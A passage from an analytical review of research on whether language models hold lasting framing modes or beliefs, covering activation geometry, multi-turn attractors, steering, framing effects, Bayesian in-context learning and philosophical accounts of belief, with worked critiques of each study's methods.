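To look for an internal counterpart, Simhi and her co-authors recorded the residual stream at the first token of each answer, 85% of the way through the network. They averaged these vectors separately for answers with and without the behaviour, then measured the angle between the two averages. The angle was 34° to 67° for refusal, 15° to 28° for sycophancy and 6° to 14° for hallucination. Across the 18 combinations of model and question set, larger angles tended to go with higher traces. The rank correlation was 0.78, where 1 means the two orders match exactly.

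They call this a "geometric trap", meaning that the further apart the two states are, the harder it is for the model to move between them. They also cite as evidence that when the behaviour changed from one answer to the next, the activations turned through only about 77% of the full angle on average, as if something held them back.

Both findings have simpler explanations. Refusals often begin with a phrase such as "I'm sorry", while right and wrong answers to a trivia question can begin with the same word. Vectors recorded at the first token of the answer would therefore be further apart for refusal than for trivia, even without a trap. The incomplete turns could come from borderline questions. A model is most likely to change its behaviour on these questions, and their activations may already lie between the two averages.

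The shuffled conversations are stronger evidence against a trap. The angles barely changed when the questions were shuffled. For LLaMA on SORRY-Bench, the angle was 67° with similar questions and 69° with shuffled ones. But across the models, the trace on that set fell from 1.57 to 1.09, so a wide separation is evidently not enough to keep a model in one state. The authors acknowledge that they have shown a correlation, not a cause. To test for a trap, they would have to reduce the separation by altering the activations and see whether the model changed its behaviour more easily.

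### Copies of a model in conversation

A lasting mode might be easier to see when no user keeps changing the subject. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had models debate 20 controversial topics, usually for 20 turns. In some debates, both sides were copies of the same model. They used a separate program that represents the meaning of sentences to convert each response into 384 numbers, then subtracted the average for the topic. This measured the models' text, not their internal states.

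The conversations started in the same region of this space and moved apart, with each model tending toward its own region. This also happened when the copies had no side to defend, and repeated runs of selected debates ended in similar places. This is good evidence that models have characteristic ways of carrying on a conversation, whatever the topic.

The numerical score for how separate these regions are is less convincing. For each model, Ko and Geiping divided two average squared distances:

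score = (average squared distance from the model's final responses to those of the nearest other model) / (average squared distance from its final responses to their own centre)

The scores ran from 1.50 to 4.08, and the study treats any score above 1 as a sign of separation. But the distance between two sets of points includes the spread within each set, so the score is always above 1 if the other set has any spread. Suppose that two models each have final responses at −1 and 1 on a line. The average squared distance between the sets is (0 + 4 + 4 + 0) / 4 = 2, and the average squared distance to the centre is 1, so the score is 2 even though the sets are identical. Five of the eight models in the study scored about 2 or less. These scores don't show that the models' regions are separate, though they may be, since points in 384 dimensions can differ in many ways that an average distance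 doesn't capture.

When two different models debated, each moved toward the other's region, though by unequal amounts. Claude Haiku moved relatively little and drew its partners toward it, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. This fits a disposition that persists only as long as the conversation supports it. To show that a model's usual region is an attractor in the mathematical sense, an experimenter would have to remove the influential partner and see whether the model returned to it. A gradual move toward a characteristic style may also be persona drift, a change in the character the model presents.

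### Regimes in written reasoning

In *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, Carson and Reisizadeh (2025) studied changes from one sentence to the next, a scale between single tokens and whole turns. They recorded the final-layer activations of eight models at the end of each sentence as the models reasoned through problems, which gave about 40,000 sentence-to-sentence steps. They then tried to predict each sentence's activation vector from the previous one.

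Their simplest model used a single linear rule for every step and explained about 51% of the variance. The errors fell into clusters, which suggested to them that the language models switch between regimes, such as breaking a problem down or putting an answer together. They therefore fitted a model with four regimes:

*h*ₜ₊₁ = *h*ₜ + *V*(*M*_z · *V*ᵀ*h*ₜ + *b*_z) + noise

Here *h*ₜ is the vector after sentence *t*, and *z* is the current regime, which has its own matrix *M* and constant *b*. *V* restricts the rule to the 40 directions in which the vectors vary most. A table of probabilities gives how likely each regime is to continue or switch to another. The model explained about 68% of the variance on reasoning it had not been fitted to.

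The four regimes clearly improve on one linear rule, but this is a weak comparison because several linear rules can also approximate a single nonlinear one. For example, suppose *y* = |*x*|, with *x* spread evenly around zero. The best straight line explains none of the variation in *y*, while two lines, one for each side of zero, explain all of it. The same rule applies throughout, so nothing has switched. A fairer test would compare the four regimes with a single nonlinear model of similar size.

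The most useful measure of persistence would be the probability that each regime continues from one sentence to the next. A regime with a 90% chance of continuing would last ten sentences on average. But Carson and Reisizadeh left out steps in which the activations hardly changed, to reduce noise. Those may be the steps in which a regime continued, so durations estimated from the remaining data could be too short. Like the macrostates of Ustaomeroglu and Qu, the regimes also seem to be stages of work on a problem rather than frames.

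### Getting in and getting out

All of these studies watch a model while it talks or reasons. Another way to study persistence is to push the model into a mode and out again. Kelly, in *Compression, Dynamics, and Control in Large Language Models*, proposes to measure how much steering each direction takes:

*A* = *R*_out / *R*_in

Kelly proposes using the ratio between *R*_in and *R*_out to distinguish four explanations of why a model stays in a mode, but reports no measurements. *R*_in is the length of the smallest steering vector that takes the model into the mode, and *R*_out is the length of the smallest one that takes it out. The model counts as being in the mode when a probe's score passes a fixed threshold.

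| Why the model stays in the mode | Predicted ratio | How it leaves as steering increases |
|---|---|---|
| The text so far makes similar text more likely | About 1 | Smoothly |
| Training reinforced entering the mode more than leaving it | Above 1, but only for modes that training targeted, such as refusal | Smoothly, though it takes more steering |
| Each new piece of text in the mode reinforces the next | Above 1 | Gradually |
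| The mode is a stable region with a barrier around it | Above 1 for all kinds of mode | Hardly at all at first, then suddenly |

The ratio alone could mislead, because it depends on where the experimenter puts the threshold. Suppose the probe's score is 0 in the ordinary state and 10 in the mode, and each unit of steering moves it by one point. With a threshold of 4, it takes 4 units to enter the mode and 6 to leave, so the ratio is 1.5 even though there is no barrier. A threshold of 5 would give a ratio of 1. How the model leaves the mode is therefore more informative than the ratio, as Kelly also recognises. If small pushes have almost no effect and a slightly larger one ends the mode at once, the choice of threshold can't explain the sudden change.

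Kelly puts most weight on path dependence, meaning that a mode is harder to leave after one history than after another, even though the model seems to be in the same state with a matching context. In a standard transformer without steering, this can't happen if the two contexts are the same text, because the activations would be the same too. If the texts differ, some difference in resistance would be unsurprising, because the model is working from different information. The test can therefore work only if steering makes the histories differ. Two runs could have the same words but different caches, because the cache keeps the keys and values computed while the steering was on.

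Kelly also cites a 2026 study in which a steering vector at first pushed large models off their task, and the models then returned to it while the steering was still on. A system near an attractor would recover this way. But the instructions were still in the text, and Kelly accepts that they might simply have regained their influence.

The same uncertainty affects any mode that a passage of text brings about, since the passage stays in the context. An experiment could test what sustains the mode. After a few neutral turns, the experimenter would delete the original passage and have the model process the remaining conversation afresh. If the mode survived, the words of the later turns would be enough to sustain it. In a second version, the experimenter would keep the stored keys and values of the later turns but prevent new tokens from attending to the passage. If the mode survived only in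 this version, it would depend on information from the passage that was carried forward in the model's activations but not in the words of the later turns. If the mode disappeared in both versions, it would depend on direct access to the passage.

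## Telling a change of frame from a change of belief

A mode that outlasted the passage that produced it could still be a belief, because beliefs last too. An observer cannot tell from a single choice whether a frame or a belief has changed, as the earlier example of the two scored items showed. It is easier to tell from many answers about the same case, because the two kinds of change affect different answers.

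### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked whether a single degree of belief can account for many different answers about one case. They tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three domains:

- Medicine. The model reads a patient's profile from a US health survey, and the unknown is whether the patient has chronic kidney disease.
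- Werewolf, a party game in which most players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf. The model reads part of a game, and the unknown is whether a particular player is one.
- Social science. The model reads the materials of a survey experiment, and the unknown is whether the average outcome was higher in condition A than in condition B.

They asked the model 16 separate questions about each case. Three asked how likely the unknown was, as a number, as one of five ranges, or in words such as "somewhat likely". One asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other 12 asked for a similar decision under a rule, at four levels of strictness and in three framings. At the 20% level, for example, the threshold framing was an instruction to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least 20%. In the cost framing, missing a sick patient was four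 times as bad as screening a healthy one. In the bet framing, the model would gain four points if the patient had the disease and lose one if not. The three rules are equivalent for anyone who wants the best average result.

Smolin and Wilder then fitted this formula to the decisions:

logit P(act) = *a* + *b* · logit(*z*)

The logit of a probability *p* is ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), the logarithm of its odds. The degree of belief *z* lies between 0 and 1 and varies by case, but is the same for all 16 answers about a case. Each of the 13 decisions has its own *a* and *b*, which are the same for every case. Because *b* is always positive, a higher degree of belief makes acting more likely. In the fitted model, the numerical probability reports are scattered around *z*, which gives *z* a definite scale.

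To test the idea, they estimated *z* for new cases from the three reports of likelihood and used it to predict the 13 decisions, and vice versa. For highly capable models, the predictions put 80% to 95% of pairs of cases in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing, and explained 60% to 90% of the variance. Weaker models were much less predictable.

These predictions used an *a* and *b* that Smolin and Wilder had already estimated for each question. In a harder test, they took the decision point from the instruction itself:

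logit P(act) = α + β · (logit *z* − logit τ)

Here τ is the threshold that the instruction implies, and α and β are the same for every framing. The paper estimates α and β from two framings and uses them to predict the decisions in the third, for example predicting the bets from the threshold and cost questions. For the most capable models, these predictions ranked the choices almost perfectly and explained about 60% to 80% of the variance, even when the new framing also came from a new domain. The predictions were considerably less accurate for less capable models.

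Smolin and Wilder added a second hidden number alongside *z*, where a frame might be expected to show up, but it did not improve the predictions. This is weak evidence against framing modes, because the prompts were not meant to induce a lasting mode in some cases and not in others. *a* and *b* would have absorbed any constant difference between the framings.

### What a frame would change in the formula

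Smolin and Wilder's formula suggests a definition of frames, though they do not use it for that. A change of belief about a case changes *z*, and with it every answer about that case, while a change of frame leaves *z* the same and changes *a* or *b* for some of the answers. The model is equally likely to act or not act when logit(*z*) = −*a*/*b*, so changing *a* moves that point. Changing *b* makes the model's choices more or less sensitive to *z*.

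Suppose *b* = 1 and *a* = 0.69 for the decision to screen a patient. Since 0.69 is about the natural logarithm of 2, this *a* doubles the odds of acting. At *z* = 0.4, the odds rise from 2:3 to 4:3, a 57% chance of recommending screening. If a change of frame reduces *a* to 0, the chance falls to 40%. If new evidence instead raises *z* to 0.6 while *a* stays at 0.69, the chance rises to 75%. The table also includes a bet on the same patient, with *b* = 1 and *a* = 0 throughout.

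| | Stated probability of disease | Chance of recommending screening | Chance of accepting the bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.40 | 57% | 40% |
| After the change of frame | 0.40 | 40% | 40% |
| After the change of belief | 0.60 | 75% | 60% |

The change of belief moves all three columns and the change of frame moves only one.

This method has a blind spot. Raising logit(*z*) by some amount *d* has the same effect as adding *b* · *d* to every *a*:

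*a* + *b* · (logit(*z*) + *d*) = (*a* + *b* · *d*) + *b* · logit(*z*)

A frame that shifted every answer about a case in this proportion, including the stated probability, would therefore count as a belief. Testing more cases helps somewhat to distinguish the two. A belief that one patient is ill does not affect answers about the next patient, but a frame that lowers the threshold for screening should lower it for both. A general belief, such as that kidney disease is common, would also affect both patients, but it would raise the stated probabilities too.

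### Framing effects in weaker and stronger models

Researchers have looked for framing effects in language models since at least 2022, when Binz and Schulz gave GPT-3 Kahneman and Tversky's choices between pairs of gambles in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*. GPT-3 showed three of the six human biases they looked for, including a preference that depended on whether the prompt described gains or losses. But it also went from a right answer to a wrong one on a well-known logic puzzle about four cards when they listed the cards in a different order. A framing effect in such a model could therefore be another sign of general instability.

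Smolin and Wilder's results are more informative because they show where in the formula the effect occurs. For three models, they plotted the value of *z* at which the model was as likely to act as not, and compared it with the threshold that the instruction implied. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three, came closest to following the instructions, and its thresholds were nearly the same in all three framings. In the weaker models, Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 4B, the thresholds differed systematically between framings that should have been equivalent. Models often needed a higher *z* to act when the decision was presented as a bet, which Smolin and Wilder note could be reasonable caution about betting.

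A change of frame should produce this pattern, in which *z* is shared and *a* or *b* differs between framings. But the pattern occurs within a single prompt, so it does not show that a frame can last.

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) reports a similar divide among 20 models choosing between gambles. Reasoning models were largely insensitive to whether the choices were worded as gains or losses, while conversational models were more sensitive to the wording than the 360 people who faced the same choices. Comparisons between versions of the same open model suggest that training in mathematical reasoning explains the difference. That would make sense, since a model that calculates the average payoff gets the same result from either wording.

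But framing affects capable models too. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and legal rights, in which someone has to decide whether to go ahead with something. The gain wording might give a 60% chance of a good outcome, and the loss wording a 40% chance of not getting it. The models had to advise "yes", "no" or "uncertain". Their advice changed with the wording in 32.4% of comparisons overall, and in 33.4% for GPT-5 and 22.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Direct reversals between "yes" and "no" were rare, at 0.63%. The most common change was from "uncertain" under the gain wording to "no" under the loss wording.

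The results may differ partly because GPT-5 is older than GPT-5.6 Terra. The tasks also differ in how much they leave open. Most of Smolin and Wilder's decisions came with an exact rule, which leaves no room for a framing effect if the model applies it correctly. The models in the advice study weren't told how good a chance has to be before it is worth taking, so the wording could settle that for them.

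It is harder to say whether the advice study found a change of frame or of belief. Both prompts state the probability, so *z* can differ little between them. But the models also rated the same action as riskier under the loss wording, by an average of 0.285 points on a five-point scale. They may have given the bad outcome more weight, or they may have taken the wording as a hint, which is the leakage problem again. When Zhang and colleagues put the probabilities into a standard form in a follow-up test, the rate of changed advice fell from 34.2% to 6.7%. This shows that how the probability was expressed caused most of the changes, but either explanation could account for that.

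Two other studies found large effects, but they provide even less evidence about the cause. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) tested 82 models on two versions of a voting problem that it treats as logically equivalent. The models chose one particular option in 4.3% of trials with one version and 68.8% with the other. *FramingQA* (2026) reports that open models with up to 70 billion parameters often answered a question correctly in one framing and wrongly in another. Those models had to answer without reasoning first.

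### The mode as a belief about the text

So far, *z* has been a degree of belief about a patient, a player or an experiment. The most serious alternative to calling a mode a frame is that it is a belief about the text itself, for example that the text is an official document or that the task is to give formal advice. A model might turn cautious after a legal notice because legal notices usually appear in documents where cautious sentences follow. It would then have something like a frame in Goffman's sense, meaning a frame that can be wrong.

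A theory of how models use their context supports this alternative. Xie and colleagues proposed in 2021 that a model's use of its context amounts to Bayesian inference. During training, on this view, a model learns many hidden patterns that could lie behind a text, such as a genre, a task or a type of speaker. The theory calls them concepts. As the model processes a text, it gives more weight to the concepts that fit and averages their predictions:

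P(continuation | text) = Σ P(continuation | concept, text) · P(concept | text)

The sum runs over all the concepts, and the last term is what the theory calls the model's belief in a concept. Each new piece of text changes it by Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the new text if the concept applies, divided by its probability if the concept doesn't apply.

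Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested the theory, mainly on the small model Llama 3.1 8B. They filled the context with up to 128 questions of the form "Is the following statement something you would say?", each with the answer that a certain character would give. One character was a psychopath and another believed that life has no meaning. They also steered the model toward the character. Their formula for the log odds that the model answers the next question as the character would is, with some letters changed to avoid confusion with the *a* and *b* above,

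log odds = *p* + *g* · *N*^(1−α) + *k* · *m*

The constant *p* is the starting point before any examples, *N* is the number of examples, and *m* is the strength of the steering. The exponent makes each example count for less than the one before. If α were 0.5, doubling the evidence would take four times as many examples. The formula predicted the model's average answers at steering strengths it had not been fitted to, with a correlation of 0.98. It also predicted how many examples it would take for the model to switch to the character's answers.

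These results weaken two kinds of evidence for modes. A successful steering experiment shows that a direction in the activations influences behaviour, but on this theory steering works by changing the model's prior belief in a concept, so it can't distinguish a frame from a belief about the text. Sudden changes in probability are also weaker evidence, because a steady change in the log odds can produce them. If the log odds climb from −4 to 4 in steps of 2, the probability goes 0.02, 0.12, 0.50, 0.88, 0.98. It hardly moves at first and then jumps, without any barrier. In Kelly's scheme for explaining why a model stays in a mode, a slow start followed by a sudden exit was the sign of a barrier. To infer a barrier from that pattern, an experimenter would have to check that the log odds also jump.

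A second study, *Stories in Space* (Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues, 2026), followed such changes through ordinary stories. It stopped the same small model after each sentence and asked it to rate from 0 to 10 how happy, sad, angry, surprising, frightening or disgusting the story was so far. The ratings rose and fell with the plot. Probes could predict them from activations the model produced while reading, before it was asked about emotions, with a typical error of 0.09 on a 0-to-1 scale. Steering toward sadness also raised the ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness. In a less technical account, Goodfire's *Meandering on Manifolds* describes the activations as reflecting "the model's evolving sense of what kind of story it is in".

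This shows that the model tracks the emotional tone of a text without being asked to. It is less clear whether the model has beliefs about the tone in the sense used by *Stories in Space*, which defines a belief state as a probability distribution. The ratings measure how sad a story is, not how the model distributes probability over different levels of sadness. An average rating of 5 could come from a model that assigns all its probability to "moderately sad", or from an uncertain one that splits it between "not sad" and "extremely sad". The experiment also covered only one model and three sets of six concepts, which the researchers chose.

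### Two senses of "belief"

In this theory, "belief" has a technical meaning much weaker than its ordinary one. *Belief Dynamics* assumes that the model's belief in a character equals the probability it gives that character's answer, and requires nothing else of the model. An actor who has read a hundred lines of a villain's part and can supply the next one therefore has a strong belief in the villain in this technical sense. In the ordinary sense, the actor believes only that the part is a villain's, and doesn't believe what the villain says.

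A model that believes, in the ordinary sense, that it is processing an official document should say so when asked and change its answer when given good evidence to the contrary. The belief should also guide other choices, such as whom to address and what to leave out. Researchers can test all of this. Until they do, success with the formula shows only that a model behaves as if it were weighing evidence about the text, not that it takes anything to be true.

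The difference matters for the claim that a framing state implies no beliefs. If framing states turned out to be ordinary beliefs about the text, evidence for a framing state would also be evidence for a belief, and the claim would be false in general. It could still be true that a framing state implies no beliefs about the question being answered. For example, a model that took a conversation to be official might answer a medical or financial question more cautiously without having any particular belief about that question.

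### Neutral turns and the order of the cues

Some evidence for lasting modes fits the Bayesian theory equally well. Suppose that the odds of a conversation being official are 1 to 9 at the start, a probability of 0.10. Three official-sounding cues then appear, each four times as likely in an official conversation as in any other. The odds become

1/9 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 64/9 ≈ 7.1

and the probability is 0.88. A neutral turn is equally likely in both kinds of conversation, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 0.88, whether there are two neutral turns or two hundred. Two contrary cues, each with a ratio of ¼, then bring the odds to 4/9 and the probability to 0.31.

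A model that only kept this tally would stay cautious through any amount of small talk, then change soon after it met contrary evidence. Volokhovych's report that modes persist through neutral turns therefore doesn't favour metastability over a belief about the text. Gradual fading wouldn't distinguish the two either, because small talk may be slightly unusual in official conversations. If each turn of small talk had a ratio of 0.8, six turns would lower the probability from 0.88 to 0.65.

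A better test is to change the order of the cues. Multiplication gives the same result in any order, so a perfect Bayesian reader ends up at 0.31 whether the three official cues come first or last. This holds only if the cues are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. A retraction, for example, means something different if it comes before the statement it retracts. To meet this condition, an experimenter could use separate snippets of text and tell the model that they appear in random order.

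A metastable mode would make the model behave differently on the same evidence depending on the order of the cues. Suppose the model enters a cautious mode when the tally passes 0.8 and leaves it only when the tally drops below 0.2. If the official cues come first, the tally rises to 0.88 and then falls to 0.31, which is not low enough to end the mode. If the contrary cues come first, the tally never gets above 0.31, so the mode never starts.

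Fading memory would also make the order of the cues matter, but in the opposite direction. The last column below shows the result if each cue's contribution to the log odds shrinks by a fifth with every cue that follows.

| Order of the five cues | Perfect tally | Mode with a barrier | Probability with fading memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three official, then two contrary | 0.31 | Cautious | 0.07 |
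| Two contrary, then three official | 0.31 | Not cautious | 0.48 |

Only an order effect that favours the early cues would therefore support metastability, and even that could have another cause. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) uses a formula in which a single parameter makes a reader either forgetful (giving recent evidence more weight) or stubborn (giving early evidence more weight). A stubborn reader discounts later cues but still responds a little to each one. With a barrier, the model's behaviour should barely change until the contrary cues are strong enough, and then the log odds of a cautious answer should drop abruptly.

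Language models depart from perfect Bayesian updating. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a consequence of exchangeability. If a model invents further data points before making its prediction, the prediction should on average stay the same, because invented data contain no new information. In Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the predictions drifted in some settings, especially after long invented sequences. These are old models, but later work also found departures. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, found that models judged biological hypotheses differently depending on the order in which they saw a series of published results. In *Elicitation Matters* (2026), the language model's final state also depended on the order of the observations, unlike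 that of a standard statistical method.

These studies found order effects without trying to induce a framing mode, so an order effect doesn't by itself show that a mode exists. An experiment on modes would need a comparison condition that replaces cues about the kind of text with cues about some ordinary fact. The order effect would have to be larger for the cues about the kind of text. An order effect doesn't rule out belief either. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) notes that people also give too much weight to early or to late evidence, and people still have beliefs.

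### Varying the framing and the facts separately

The closest experiment so far varied the wording of a choice and how much the model could read about it. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) used four problems like the disease problem, each worded both as a gain and as a loss. Before choosing, a model could open either no cards or up to two, three or four cards with further details. Without cards, all six models chose the safe option 27 to 79 percentage points less often under the loss wording. With two cards, the gap was smaller in every model.

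In their figures for GPT-4o-mini, the frame appears about equally strong with and without added information. Without cards, the model chose the safe option 83% of the time under the gain wording and 23% under the loss wording. With two cards, it did so 96% and 60% of the time, so the gap fell from 60 points to 36. But in both conditions, the odds of choosing the safe option were about 16 times as high under the gain wording. Most of the cards gave reasons against the risky option, and they raised both percentages, but the gain percentage was already high and had little room to rise. In the formula, this looks like a constant difference in *a* on top of a change in the facts.

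The comparison is rough, because the prompt's layout also changed when cards were available, and with four cards this model's gap grew to 66 points. Chandramouli and Gernand also asked only for choices. To separate frame from belief, an experiment needs facts that point in both directions and questions about what the model takes the facts to be.

A two-by-two design would provide both. In the kidney example, the experimenter writes two versions of a patient's profile, one with low risk and one with high risk. Each profile is followed by either an official, procedural passage or a plain one of the same length, neither of which mentions health. The experimenter also tells the model that a coin toss picked the passage, so the passage can't be a hint about the patient. The experimenter then asks for the probability of disease and for a recommendation about screening in separate runs, so that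 one answer can't influence the other.

Suppose, as before, that the profiles give *z* = 0.4 and *z* = 0.6, and that the official passage doubles the odds of recommending screening.

| Profile and passage | Screening recommended | Stated probability if the passage changes the frame | Stated probability if the passage changes the belief about the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk, plain | 40% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
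| Low risk, official | 57% | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| High risk, plain | 60% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| High risk, official | 75% | 0.60 | 0.75 |

The recommendations are the same on both readings, so only the stated probabilities can distinguish the two readings. The experimenter should compare log odds, for the reason GPT-4o-mini's results illustrate. If the passage changes only *a*, the gap in log odds between the two profiles will be the same after either passage. If it changes *b*, the gap will grow or shrink, which would mean the frame has changed how much weight the model gives the facts about the patient.

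A belief about the kind of text predicts the same numbers as a frame in this table, since it too leaves the patient's risk alone. To test for it, the experimenter would add a question about whether the conversation is official, and a condition in which the model learns that the passage came from an unrelated file by mistake. The three readings then predict different results:

- If the passage changes the belief about the patient, the stated probability of disease will rise along with the recommendations.
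- If it changes a belief about the text, the model will be more likely to call the conversation official. The correction will reverse that answer, and the extra recommendations will disappear with it.
- If it changes the frame without any such belief, the model may correctly say that the passage is irrelevant and still recommend screening more often, much as people can see someone through a stereotype they reject.

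The third result would count against an ordinary belief about the text, but a defender of the technical sense could still say that the official passage was stronger evidence than the correction. To test that explanation, the experimenter would first have to measure the effects of the passage and the correction in separate runs, convert each effect into a likelihood ratio, and use the two ratios to predict the recommendations when both are present.

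## Evidence against attributing beliefs, and what each theory of belief makes of it

An experiment of this kind can show that a mode does not change the model's view of the facts, but not whether the model has such a view at all. Whether it has one depends partly on what a belief is. Philosophers disagree about whether representing something as true, responding to evidence or guiding action is essential to belief, so the same finding can be strong evidence against belief on one theory and very weak evidence on another.

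### What a belief requires

On representational accounts, which the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske defended, a model believes that cakes bake at 350°F if one of its internal states represents this and plays the right part in producing its behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), collect five conditions that philosophers have placed on representation. The state should carry information about the world, cause behaviour, take part in reasoning that resembles ordinary human reasoning, share the structure of what it represents, and owe its role to a process of selection, such as evolution in animals or training in models. They argue that language models meet all five.

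One of Goldstein and Levinstein's main examples is Othello-GPT, a language model that other researchers trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Probes could read from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. When the researchers edited the activations for a square, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the edited board. This is good evidence that the model represents the board. But Goldstein and Levinstein accept that representing something isn't enough for believing it, because a belief must also guide action, and they find the evidence about action inconclusive.

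Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, turn the representational view into four standards that researchers can test:

- Accuracy. What the state marks as true should mostly be true, at least on settled questions where the model ought to know the answer.
- Coherence. The state should not mark both a sentence and its negation as true, and it should treat a paraphrase like the original. It should also cover combinations, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author".
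- Uniformity. The same method should read the state correctly in every subject. If "true" pointed one way for cities and the opposite way for cakes, the state would fall short.
- Use. The model should draw on the state when it works out what to write.

A state can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree, and no single standard is enough. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier examined probes that detected true statements with over 80% accuracy. Once they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The probes had evidently detected something that correlated with truth in the original sentences. Coherence alone doesn't identify belief either, because the property of being believed by most Westerners is also fairly coherent across sentences.

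Interpretationists, among them Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, attribute beliefs on the basis of behaviour instead. In a version by Goldstein and Lederman (2025), which Smolin and Wilder quote, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. On this view, beliefs and desires have to be attributed together. Someone who sets the oven to 350°F may want a good cake and think that temperature is right, or may want to ruin the cake and think that temperature will do it. We can tell which only by looking at more of their behaviour.

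Dispositional accounts also concern what a person tends to do, but they take one belief at a time. In his 2002 account, Eric Schwitzgebel compares the person with a stereotype of someone who holds the belief. Someone who fits the stereotype for believing that a cake should bake at 350°F sets the oven to that temperature, gives that figure when asked, feels surprise at a recipe that calls for 450°F, and concludes that the cake will burn. A person has the belief if they match most of the stereotype and lacks it if they match little. For people in between, there may be no further fact that settles whether they have it. Because the stereotype includes feelings such as surprise, a model might match only part of it, even if it behaves just as a believer would.

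### Shanahan's caution and the case for full attribution

Some philosophers and computer scientists think they can answer the question without any testing. Murray Shanahan warned in 2022 against saying that a bare language model knows things, because "all it does, at a fundamental level, is sequence prediction". Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with how it reaches that goal. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, and humans came to track the truth as a by-product. A model that has to predict the next word of a physics textbook might likewise do better by representing some physics.

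The reply defeats the argument from training but shows only that a model could have beliefs. Shanahan's advice about language is still sensible when nobody has tested whether a model does more than predict. If a model has been seen to give only one deferential answer, saying that it "believes" the user is an expert suggests, without evidence, that the same state would show up elsewhere.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever take the opposite position in *Going Whole Hog* (2025). As Goldstein and Levinstein describe it, they argue directly from the fact that models can answer questions and make suggestions to the conclusion that models have beliefs and desires. They do not first choose a theory of belief and check whether models satisfy it. This argument is attractive because it starts from something every user can observe. But a speaking clock also tells callers the time, and nobody thinks it has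 beliefs. To exclude the clock, a defender of full attribution has to say what more a model does, such as applying the same information to new tasks and revising it when it turns out to be wrong. These are the same features that the theories and experiments are about.

### Probabilities that do not add up

Suppose an election has three candidates, and a model puts their chances of winning at 50%, 40% and 25% in three separate conversations. These figures add up to 115%. If the model treated them as fair prices, it would pay 50, 40 and 25 cents for three tickets that each pay a dollar if the named candidate wins. It would spend $1.15 and get back $1, whoever won. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book, and one exists whenever probabilities break the rules of probability theory.

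*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) applies this test to language models. The model answers yes-or-no questions about future political, economic, technological and social events in independent interactions, and the test is whether one probability distribution could account for all the answers. Smolin and Wilder cite *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen and colleagues, 2026) and an earlier study by Zhu and Griffiths as evidence that models' stated probabilities do break the rules.

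People also break the rules of probability. According to support theory, which *Beyond Calibration* (2026) summarises, the probabilities people give to an event and its opposite add up to about 100%, but those they give to three or more alternatives add up to more, as in the election example. Spelling out the parts of a possibility also makes it seem more likely. The paper describes language models' errors as reminiscent of these human ones. This kind of incoherence therefore doesn't rule out belief, since people have beliefs despite it.

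This reply shows that some incoherence is compatible with belief, but it is not evidence that models have beliefs. A program that had merely absorbed human estimates from its training text could reproduce the errors in those estimates.

A second reply concerns measurement. *Beyond Calibration* points out that a language model has no single probability for an answer. The most probable first token may point to a different answer from the one the model would go on to write. The model may also divide its probability between several wordings of the same answer, or give an option a higher probability because of its label. Percentages that a model states in words tend to be round numbers. A total of 115% could therefore come from how the model reports its estimates, even if the estimates were coherent.

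For these reasons, the size and pattern of the errors matter more than the fact that there are errors. If a model's three figures always came to 115% but kept the candidates in the right order and moved sensibly with each new poll, the model would be like a thermometer that reads a little high. The case for attributing a belief would be much weaker if the model ranked the candidates differently each time someone rephrased the question, because its figures would not reflect any stable estimate.

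### Confidence that does not match action

A model might also state one degree of confidence and act on another. Smolin and Wilder give the example of a model that gives an event a 60% chance but turns down a bet on it at two-to-one odds. The bet wins two points if the event happens and loses one if it doesn't, so at 60% it gains an average of 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 points. They cite *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal et al., 2025) as evidence that models act inconsistently with the beliefs they state.

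But a single refused bet is weak evidence about belief, since what someone does also depends on what they want. A person may think a bet favours them and still refuse it because they dislike gambling. To use a mismatch as evidence against belief, an experimenter needs a test that works whatever the model wants.

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin et al., 2026) derives two conditions that must hold if the probability a model states is the belief it acts on. The derivation allows the model any preferences and some randomness in its choices. The first condition is monotonicity: when the model chooses whether to treat a patient, it should choose treatment more often as the risk it states rises. The second is sufficiency, meaning that the stated probability contains all the information about the outcome that the model used in its decision.

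To illustrate sufficiency, suppose a model states a 30% risk of disease for each of 200 patients, and 60 of them are ill, so the stated risk is exactly right on average.

| Stated risk 30% | Patients | Ill | Share ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model recommends treatment | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Model recommends no treatment | 100 | 20 | 20% |

The model's recommendations single out the sicker patients, though it gives every patient the same 30% risk. It must have used information about the patients that the 30% figure doesn't reflect.

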